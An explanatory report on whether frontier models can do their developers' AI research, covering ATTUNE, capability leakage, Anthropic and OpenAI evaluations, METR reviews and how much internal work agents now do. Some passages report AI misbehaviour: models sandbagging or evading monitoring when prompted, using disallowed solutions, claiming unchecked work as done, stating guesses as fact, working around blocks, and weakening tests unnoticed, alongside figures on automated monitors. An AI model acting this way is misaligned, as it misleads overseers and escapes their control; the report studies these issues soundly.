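# Using a Frontier Model to Reproduce Its Developer's AI Research: Capability, Leakage and Usage Restrictions

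## What does it mean for a model to reproduce its developer's research?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies build such models and sell access to them, and some of their customers also build models. Suppose an engineer at one of those customers is running a training job on several thousand chips, and it is slower than it should be. She gives the logs to a rival's public model and asks for the cause. If the answer is right, the rival's model has done part of her company's AI R&D, which is the research and engineering that produces new AI models, including work on training code, experiments and chips.

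*ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that does roughly this without supervision. A training run's recipe is the group of settings that divide the model among the graphics processing units (GPUs), trade memory against speed, and schedule traffic between chips. ATTUNE gives a working recipe to a coding agent, a language model with permission to run commands and edit files. The agent runs a short benchmark, reads the timing and memory figures, and writes down a hypothesis about the bottleneck. It then reads the source code behind the relevant setting, changes that setting and reruns the benchmark. Scripts outside the agent's control accept the new recipe only if the gain exceeds the noise between runs (3% by default), and they block changes known to alter what the model learns.

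The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, and sped up seven of the eight public recipes it was tested on. The gains on four recipes from the chip maker NVIDIA ranged from 7% to 26%. On MiniMax-M2, speed per GPU rose to 2.6 times the starting figure, but the starting point was poor because the team had moved a recipe designed for 128 GPUs onto 64, where it used 3.2% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Amazon also uses ATTUNE on its own production jobs, where recipes that in-house experts had already tuned became 1.7 times faster on average.

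This kind of help is usually called uplift, meaning how much faster or better people do a task with a model than without it. The ATTUNE figures compare recipes with each other, so strictly speaking they do not measure uplift. Measuring it would require comparable engineers doing the job with and without the agent.

### How developers build a frontier model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The main expenses and the resources in short supply differ from one stage of development to the next.

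The work starts with data. Developers and their contractors collect text, images and code, much of it from the public internet, then remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and balance the topics. Raw text is easier to find than people who know what to keep, and the filtering methods are often private. Developers also use existing models to write part of the training data, called synthetic data.

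Pre-training comes next. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training program adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the scarce input is compute, the industry's word for computing power. A run of that size also leaves little room for trial and error. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how one developer dealt with this. OpenAI trained small models first and fitted a curve to their results:

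L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting the next word, and C is the compute spent on training. The constants a, b and c come from the small runs, and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. The formula is easy to copy, but it is hard to build training software predictable enough that the loss of a huge run still fits the formula, and OpenAI did not publish how it did that.

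Distributed training is the engineering that lets thousands of chips work on one model. Engineers combine several ways of dividing the job. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model, processes different examples, and pools its corrections with the other groups before the next step. In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold successive layers and pass partial results along, and in tensor parallelism, several GPUs share a single layer. All of these make the chips wait for one another, so one slow chip can hold up the whole run, often without any error message. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), operators could identify slow machines only after noticing that sessions ran at different speeds.

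This is the problem the engineer brought to the model, and it can waste a lot of compute. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, found that slowdowns in one 4,096-GPU job at Tencent had wasted about 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of the job's compute. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 pre-training jobs that ran at ByteDance in early 2024. They estimated how fast each job would have run without slow workers and found a delay of at least 10% in 42.5% of them. More often than not, the engineers had divided the layers unevenly, some batches contained longer texts than others, or the programming language had paused to clear its memory. Faulty machines were not a significant cause. Finding the cause of a slowdown like these takes someone who understands the whole system.

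Some companies have built conventional tools for this purpose. *CCL-D* (2026) describes one that ran for a year on a 4,000-GPU cluster and located the affected chip within six minutes, whereas a full diagnosis by older methods took hours or even days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes another, which collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. So a company without such tools, or without the people to write them, gains the most from asking a rival's model.

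Post-training makes the raw model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and then reward good outputs. People judge the outputs or, in mathematics and code, a program checks the answers. This stage needs less compute than pre-training but a great deal of skilled labour. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

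Between rounds of post-training, developers evaluate the model and decide whether to continue. Good tests for this are scarce, since scores before release often overstate how useful a model is in practice.

All of this work depends on chips. A recipe that suits one cluster seldom suits another, and some developers plan model and hardware together. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the launch post for a coding model, describes the model as co-designed for a particular NVIDIA system. Few AI companies employ the specialists needed to design a chip.

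Anthropic calls part of this chain "frontier LLM development" and restricts Claude Fable 5's help with it. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports the models' tests, risks and safeguards at release, gives pre-training pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and accelerator (AI chip) design as examples. One researcher, in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), called the border between this category and the rest of AI research extremely blurry. The stages above support this view to some extent, since ATTUNE's work on post-training jobs uses the same skills and much of the same software as work on pre-training.

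### Why developers stopped publishing their methods

The GPT-4 report is usually cited as marking the change. It gives GPT-4's results on dozens of exams, including the bar exam, but omits the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, training data composition and training method. OpenAI's stated reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

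Both reasons apply because a method that took months and a great deal of money to find is cheap to copy once someone has written it down, whether for a competitor or for a careless or malicious group. Withholding the details serves both purposes, so an outsider cannot tell from that alone how much weight each reason carried. OpenAI did say it would give further details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these considerations.

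Three years later, developers routinely leave out such details. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 runs to more than 300 pages but covers the training data and process in four short paragraphs. They describe the data as "a proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material and give no figures for model size, compute or quantity of data.

Developers also have reasons not to disclose how they use their own models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue for more disclosure but accept that it could help competitors. A description of where a company uses models in its training pipeline could reveal a proprietary workflow, and details of its compute allocation could reveal a new pre-training run well before release. Charnock and colleagues think that public summaries and fuller reports to auditors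 would address most of these concerns.

The change is not uniform. Staff at Amazon, Tencent and ByteDance all published the work on slow training runs described above, and Amazon released ATTUNE's code and a leaderboard of more than 60 verified recipes. Still, Fan and colleagues observe that teams rarely publish recipes found by trial and error, so most teams repeat the search. A research moat is a research advantage that rivals cannot quickly copy, such as compute, unpublished methods or better tools. Secrecy protects unpublished methods only while rediscovering them is slow and expensive, and a model that is good at AI R&D could make it quick and cheap.

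### Using a model inside the company and selling access to it

OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. The research team also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run. This is like the opening case, except that no rival is involved. The evidence is weaker than Amazon's because it comes from a launch post that doesn't say how much time was saved. OpenAI made the model available on its paid ChatGPT plans the day it was announced.

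Internal use and sale therefore overlap, and definitions of internal deployment handle this differently. Some researchers call a model internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. Charnock and colleagues apply the term to any model that does privileged work, such as AI R&D, generating training data, running evaluations or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the company also sells it. Their definition suits this subject better, because the worry about rivals arises when the model that does the privileged work is also on sale.

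The two settings differ mostly in the resources available to the model. Inside the company, it can work with the developer's codebase, past experiments, failed attempts and GPUs, and staff can use it before release. A customer buys only the model and has to supply the rest, so a company with a large cluster and a mature codebase can do far more AI R&D with the same subscription than a small university group can. The developer can also restrict what customers do with the model while letting its own staff use it fully.

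### Three routes from the developer to the user

Capability leakage occurs when others gain a developer's capability by using its model, without stealing the model's weights. It can happen in at least three ways, which need different defences.

In the labour route, the model does research work for the customer, as in ATTUNE. In the tests with Claude Opus 4.8, the agent had no web access and worked from the training software's source code, the logs of Amazon's own runs, and instructions and past lessons that Amazon supplied. The procedure did not depend on knowing how Anthropic trains Claude. It produced a faster recipe, which Amazon kept.

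Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model until the student behaves similarly. It can require little data, and the *International AI Safety Report* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly advance the frontier. It does spread existing capabilities, including those of models whose weights are private, which is why Anthropic tries to detect and block it.

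The remaining route is disclosure, in which the model reveals how its developer built it. A model can reveal only what it learned in training or received as input. OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on a dataset drawn from its internal codebase and noted that this dataset was not in the training set. A model trained on such code might repeat parts of it. A rival would have trouble using the answer, though, because models sometimes fabricate details and the rival would have no copy of the secret to check against.

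This report is mainly about the labour route, which doesn't require any secret to change hands. It is also the hardest route to separate from ordinary business, because a request to speed up a training job looks much the same whether it comes from an advertising company, a university or a direct competitor. From the developer's side, the service can be called leakage if it includes the skill that kept the developer ahead, even though the customer has paid for it. Unlike distillation, labour isn't limited to the teacher's level, so a customer with good data and enough GPUs could use the model's work to build something better than the model.

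### Three senses of "reproduce"

Claims that a model can reproduce its developer's research may mean quite different things.

Reproducing a published result means getting the reported outcome by following the published description. Before tuning anything, Fan and colleagues reran NVIDIA's four recipes on the type of chip NVIDIA had written them for. Three came within 2% of the published speed and one within 8%, so even a complete recipe does not guarantee an exact match. When a model reproduces a result, success is easy to check, but the model may be relying partly on memory of the original paper, which could be in its training data.

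A model rediscovers an unpublished result when it independently finds something a developer found and kept secret. This is the valuable case for a rival, because the rival gains the knowledge the developer was protecting. A model produces a new result when it finds something nobody had found before, which matters less for catching up with one company than for how fast the whole field moves.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has found something new or rediscovered existing work. ATTUNE gained 26% on Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), mainly by dropping one form of parallelism and switching to a newer version of a core routine. Other companies may have used the same combination for a year, or nobody may have tried it. A developer can more easily check for overlap with its own work, by giving its model a problem that its staff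 have already solved in private and comparing the two answers.

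## How do developers test a model on their own research work?

For several generations of models, Anthropic relied on a set of self-contained exercises, which it calls "rule-out" evaluations. It only later began testing models on problems that its own staff had already solved.

For its rule-out tests, Anthropic picked skills that a model would need to speed up AI R&D, such as making training code run faster, and built a task around each. A model that fails these tasks lacks skills the research requires, so it can't be speeding the research up much. Anthropic could then place the model below its AI R&D threshold, the level of research capability at which the company's safety policy calls for stronger measures.

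Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a model could write very fast code and still be unable to choose an experiment worth running. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could greatly speed up its research. A model with that ability would pass the test 99% of the time, and a model without it 80% of the time. A failure then cuts the developer's estimate from 10% to about 0.6%, while a pass raises it only to about 12%. These numbers are invented, but the result is similarly lopsided whenever models without the ability usually pass. Once every new model passes, the developer no longer sees the more informative failures, and evaluators call the test saturated.

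A failure is informative only if the model performed as well as it could. Anthropic runs each task 30 times and, for most tasks, reports the maximum. It also tests versions of a model from different points in training and counts the highest score. This makes it harder for the model to fail, as a test meant to rule out a capability requires, but a passing score then reflects the model's best performance rather than its typical one. A model might also underperform on purpose. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers who pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring found that it could do this without detection. Because the testers had asked for this behavior, the finding leaves open whether the model would do it unprompted.

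### Anthropic's tasks

Anthropic described the tasks in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Most come with an expert's reference solution, and Anthropic estimated how many hours of skilled human work certain scores represent. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, has newer results. Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, so Anthropic used it to measure the model's full ability. Mythos Preview is an earlier Anthropic model, from April 2026.

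| Task | Expert hours for a given score | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel optimisation (best speed-up) | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours | 190× | 399.42× | 430.93× |
| Small language model training (average speed-up) | above 4× = 4–8 hours | 30.75× | 60.81× | 69.61× |
| Time-series forecasting (error; lower is better) | below 5.3 = 40 hours | 5.86 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
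| Robot control (highest score) | above 12 = 4 hours | 20.96 | 30.87 | 29.54 |
| Compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% = 40 hours | 65.83% | 77.2% | 85.3% |

A kernel is a small routine that does heavy arithmetic on a chip, and the kernel task is to make such routines run faster. The time an expert needs rises much faster than the speed-up. Going from 200× to 300× takes an expert another 32 hours. Anthropic gives no equivalent above 300×, so Mythos 5's 430.93× corresponds only to "more than 40 hours" of expert work.

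Opus 4.6's result on the same task depended heavily on its scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. The model reached 190× with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427× with an experimental one. An evaluator with only the standard scaffold would have estimated that the model could do just under a day of expert work, when it could do more than a week's. On two parts of the task, Opus 4.6 also used solutions that the instructions disallowed.

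In the training task, the model receives a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor (CPU) and must make it run faster. The expert's solution is four times faster than the starting code. Anthropic chose this task because it has many possible improvements, some much more effective than others, and because it is directly relevant to training language models.

Anthropic chose time-series forecasting, which means predicting later values in a sequence from earlier ones, because it wanted a typical machine-learning problem from 2012 to 2022 where a training run takes minutes and the model can try many designs. In the robot-control task, the model must train a four-legged robot to move well within a limited training budget, which requires some understanding of both physics and learning algorithms. The February card also included a task in which the model wrote a scaffold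 to help a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 3, with a text-based problem. Anthropic left this task out of the June table because its score cannot go above 1 and no longer distinguishes between recent models.

In the compiler task, the model gets the specification of an unusual new programming language and a set of test cases. It must write a compiler, which translates programs in that language into code a computer can run. This is the only task in the suite that Mythos 5 did not pass. Opus 4.6 fell 24 percentage points short of the 90% threshold in February, and Mythos 5 fell less than 5 points short in June.

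A separate suite, closer to Anthropic's own work, uses training materials for alignment research (research on making models behave as intended) and scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers have done. Anthropic set a threshold of 0.6 and treated a lower score as ruling out the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, both slightly above the threshold, so this suite could no longer be used to rule out that ability either.

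The hour equivalents are rough. Anthropic also gave Opus 4.6 a set of 45 real software bugs, each of which should take an engineer more than an hour to fix. The model solved 21.24 on average, just short of the 50% threshold. Yet it passed exercises rated at eight hours, probably because only the exercises give it a score to improve.

### What a 69-fold speed-up amounts to

For each of about 30 separate attempts, Anthropic divides the original training time by the fastest time the model achieved with all correctness tests passing. The training score is the average of these results. A program that originally took 100 minutes would take about 86 seconds with a 69.61× speed-up and 25 minutes with the expert's 4× speed-up.

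A few very good attempts can raise the average speed-up well above the speed-up calculated from the average run time. Suppose the original run takes 100 minutes, and half the attempts reach a 20× speed-up while the other half reach 120×. The average speed-up is 70×. But the runs take 5 minutes at 20× and 50 seconds at 120×, averaging just under 3 minutes, which is 34 times faster than the original.

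Frontier research does not speed up by anything like this factor, for several reasons. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, since an expert can make it four times faster in a day. Frontier developers have already put far more work than that into their training code, and even ATTUNE averaged only a 1.7-fold gain on recipes that experts had tuned. The task also runs on one processor, which avoids the difficulties of distributed training, and it is small enough to rerun many times, unlike a frontier pre-training run.

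The rest comes from arithmetic that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of total research time that goes into work the model can accelerate, and s the speed-up on that share. The overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With s at 69.61, S is about 1.25 if p is 20% and about 1.97 if p is 50%. A laboratory that spent half its time on such work and got the full benefit would therefore not quite double its pace, and Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling when it applies its threshold. The formula leaves out the compute that faster code frees for more or larger experiments. How much this helps depends on whether the laboratory is short of compute or short of good ideas.

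### The June 2026 re-run

While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic found a mistake that had affected every earlier result on the training task. The virtual machines that ran the test could have different types of processor, and the measured speed-up varied with the type. Anthropic fixed the configuration and reran the test on all its recent models.

| Model | Published speed-up | June 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
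| Opus 4 | 2.993× | 3.95× |
| Opus 4.1 | 2.837× | 3.34× |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5× | 6.55× |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× |
| Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33× | 35.52× |
| Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× |
| Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× |
| Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64× |
| Mythos 5 | none | 69.61× |

In the corrected figures, only Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 fall below the expert's 4×. Sonnet 4.5 and every later model reached or exceeded it, so the test had stopped ruling anything out several releases before Anthropic stopped relying on it. The corrected figures still show a steep rise over about a year.

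Comparisons between neighbouring models are less reliable. Mythos 5 would look 64% better than Mythos Preview using the old figure for Mythos Preview, but it is 14% better using the new one. Anthropic considers this the most important result of the re-run, because a moderate gain fits its view that Mythos 5 is a normal step forward. Sonnet 4.6 also moved from well below Opus 4.6 to above it.

Mythos Preview therefore has two scores, 42.42× from the mixed processors and 60.81× from the fixed configuration, and only the second is comparable with Mythos 5's score. A third figure, about 52×, has also circulated. It appears in neither column of Anthropic's table, and Anthropic's account of the re-run does not explain it, but it may be an average over a different batch of runs on the old set-up. There are discrepancies in other models' figures too. The February card gives Opus 4.6 a speed-up of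 34×, while the June table lists 30.09×, and the Sonnet 4.6 card mistakenly printed 16.53×, the figure for Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.8 came later than Opus 4.7 but scored far lower on average. Anthropic read its transcripts and found that it typically made one round of further improvements, judged the result good enough and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. The average score therefore depends on persistence as well as skill, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse at the work.

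### Tests built from past work

Problems that a developer's staff solved in private also make harder tests, and OpenAI uses two such tests. In one, the model has to replicate pull requests, which are changes to shared code that employees proposed. In the other, it has to diagnose a problem that once delayed research at the company.

The pull-request test is easier to interpret because there is an employee's finished change to compare against. But the employee had already worked out what needed changing, so the model doesn't have to. Diagnosis is closer to research because the model has to find a problem's cause among many possible ones. The engineer with the slow training run brought this task to a rival's model.

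OpenAI also replays employees' work to test how a model behaves. In a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour roughly half as many times as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about whether OpenAI can trust the model with its codebase, but does not measure how much research the model can do.

Anthropic has since built its own diagnosis test, called CoBench, and reported results from it in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The model gets a past snapshot of Anthropic's codebase, logs, internal messages and documents, and has to find the root cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. The snapshot does not contain their answer. A second model grades the diagnosis against the cause the engineers identified.

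Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and perhaps much higher. Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The same reasoning applied to the older suite, and it works again here because models still fail.

CoBench has weaknesses too. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, although staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suspects Mythos 5.1 runs shorter investigations on the same budget, which would be a milder version of the Opus 4.8 problem. Anthropic set the 85% bar by its own judgement, and nobody outside the company can rerun the test because it consists of private records.

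Amazon instead tested its Nova 2.0 Lite model on RE-Bench, a public set of open-ended machine-learning tasks (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*). In each task, an agent gets a partly written codebase, a limited compute budget and a goal, and works alone in an isolated environment. Amazon concluded that the model was within the company's safety thresholds, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed the results. Outsiders can repeat a test on public tasks and use it to compare companies, but discussion of the tasks may end up in a model's training data.

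According to a forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the GPT-5.5 system card listed external evaluators for every risk category OpenAI tracked except AI self-improvement. OpenAI's tests from its own work may well be good, but if the post is right, only the company judged the results.

### METR's test of Mythos 5

Anthropic gave METR access to a pre-release version of Mythos 5, along with a small amount of other information about its capabilities. METR wanted a quick upper bound on the difficulty of tasks the model could complete, so it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of which focused on R&D.

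Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that METR had not seen any public model solve. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

METR could not set an upper bound on the model's ability from these tests because it had too few tasks that the model reliably failed for lack of ability. It said that it would have to develop more hard tasks to provide a bound by testing alone. Its results and information from Anthropic were both consistent with ordinary progress along the existing trend. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was likely unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". It added that a more confident answer would take more time, more evaluations and more information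 from Anthropic.

METR's conclusion matches Anthropic's own assessment, as Anthropic points out, but it is only partly independent because some of the evidence behind it came from Anthropic.

The shortage of hard tasks is also a problem for proposals that rely on METR as a referee. The forum post on OpenAI's threshold suggests that developers should halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Measuring a two-month horizon would require tasks of about that length, and METR was already short of hard tasks in June.

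For Mythos 5.1, METR changed its approach and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI R&D capability. METR also used a source that it could not disclose. It had access to the model for ten working days and ran three evaluations. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. Another required the model to do open-ended research and write a report, and the third tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

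Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at the training competition, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was below expert level on the other two tasks, which need more judgement. METR attributes the difference to current models being strongest where success has a clear numerical measure and feedback is plentiful. It suspects that much real AI R&D lacks these conditions, and that feedback there is rarer and more expensive, so researchers have to predict which experiments will be useful.

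Every task in Anthropic's old suite has a numerical score, and the model can usually check its progress many times before it finishes. If METR is right that models do best under these conditions, the suite was always going to saturate early.

### What remains when every model passes

By February 2026 Anthropic had decided that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule anything out. It based its judgement on Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether, after three months of work on its tools and scaffolding, the model could more likely than not replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it.

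Some of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes, so Anthropic followed up with all five. Each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as none out of 16. Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the eleven who had said no.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how much Anthropic relied on this survey. Anthropic argued that because Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job, the risk that it or any weaker Anthropic model would automate any kind of R&D was very low. METR (2026) found several faults with this argument. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. More importantly, a model might substantially speed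 up AI R&D well before it could replace anyone, and the survey question does not address that possibility.

Anthropic's published case that the risk was very low was weak, and METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. But METR accepted that later evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, indicated that the model was incapable of such R&D, so the conclusion was probably right.

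For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave most weight to everyday use by its staff. It used Claude to search 886 sessions for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 sessions the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it had reported work as done or checked when it was not, and in 9 it had worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case Claude was monitoring a software release and reported that the release looked healthy. It had searched for one type of error while about 77,000 of another type accumulated under different names.

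This is reasonable evidence that the model can't replace a researcher, particularly a senior one. It is weaker evidence about whether the model speeds up research, because a researcher who catches such mistakes may still get more done with it. Claude may also miss some of its own errors when it is used to find them.

Anthropic checks whether its models are improving faster than they used to by combining many benchmark scores into a single number, using its own version of an index from the research institute Epoch AI. Mythos 5 scored 161.29 in June, and Mythos Preview's best version scored 158.91. Both are above the older trend line by a similar amount, which Anthropic interprets as one jump rather than continuing acceleration. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and Anthropic recalculates the index whenever it adds models. By September, Mythos 5's score had fallen to 159.46. An index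 this noisy could show a large change of pace but might miss a modest one for some time.

Anthropic did not run the old automated suite on Mythos 5.1. In its August 2026 risk report, it still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests had saturated and it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration. It also warned that its remaining indicators lag, so it would struggle to measure an acceleration that had just begun.

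## How much of their research do developers now hand to their models?

When a company's models pass most of its tests, the best remaining evidence is how its staff use the models. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in 2026. In almost every case, the company chose the measure, collected the data and scored the results itself, often with its own models as judges. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside that autumn, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

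### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

The simplest measure is the share of merged code that a model wrote. Merged code is the changes a company has accepted into its shared codebase. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, cites a launch post in which Anthropic reported that the share had passed 90% by November. Apollo Research tests AI systems for deceptive and unsafe behaviour.

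This figure measures who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do, and it is a poor guide to speed. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, gave part of the reason. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the rest goes into work that every project needs, such as interpreting results, then even if coding took no time, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. If a company's code output grows by more than that, either the rest of the job has become faster too or some of the extra code isn't worth much.

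In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, "AI collaborates", the model does large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the choices and fit the parts together. At AL4, "AI leads", the model does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects it and approves the output. At AL5, the model would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use.

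According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. Claude led 26% of AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so people were still directing Claude closely in roughly two-thirds of it.

The rise is too large to dismiss, but it may partly reflect a change in working habits. The line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directs the model, so a team that stops giving step-by-step instructions can move from AL3 to AL4 with the same model. Slack messages also capture only what staff thought worth writing down. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using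 AI to evaluate AI's work. Pistillo and colleagues add that an average can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task.

The index also doesn't measure how well Claude did the work. Anthropic's search of 886 Mythos 5 sessions gives some idea: at most 66 of them, or about 7%, contained one of the three kinds of mistake described earlier. But research projects take many sessions. If mistakes were independent and equally likely in each session, a ten-session project would have a slightly better than even chance of containing at least one. This helps to explain how a model can lead a quarter of the work and still be unable to replace a researcher.

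### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Some of the evidence came from an AI classifier that judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. However, in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once. The definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, but a few days is several times longer than four to eight hours. OpenAI also left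 out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may include failures that are hard to spot.

Changes in staff behaviour are stronger evidence that researchers are handing work to models. Posts in the main internal channel where OpenAI's researchers ask other teams for technical help fell during 2026, and as far as OpenAI knew, the requests had not moved to another channel run by people. One team stopped holding its help sessions. The number of experiments per researcher also rose, reaching a record in August, although OpenAI's computing power had grown considerably as well. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

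*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up OpenAI published on 18 November, estimated that agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results differed greatly between kinds of work. The table below combines OpenAI's headline figures with two more from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

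| Kind of task | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for users) | 25% |

The engineer with the slow training run would get both kinds of help. Watching the run and answering questions about it belong near the top of the table. Rewriting the software that coordinates thousands of chips is probably closer to the bottom, where the agents still fail most of the time.

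OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The success rate could rise if researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of it, or fall if researchers come to trust the agents and try harder tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) points out that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

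Use grew even faster than success. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000. These amounts overstate what OpenAI paid if its list prices include a profit. The agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, compared with 0.5 in May. This includes all running time, whether or not it produced anything useful.

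### Who checks the work and who makes the decisions

Pistillo and colleagues use the word "Handoff" for the gradual delegation of all AI R&D to a company's own agents, until no human remains in the loop. They divide Handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. In their view, the companies have almost finished handing over the work and are moving quickly on review, but are slower to hand over decisions.

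Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people reviewed about 0.0001% or less of agent activity at Anthropic, and estimate between 0.001% and 0.01% at OpenAI. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system read the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automated checks, and about 50 of those reached a person.

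These percentages cover only dedicated safety review. The researchers who assign the tasks also see the results, so the share of work that some human looks at must be far higher. But a researcher checking whether code runs may not notice that an agent has weakened a test. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic acknowledged that teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

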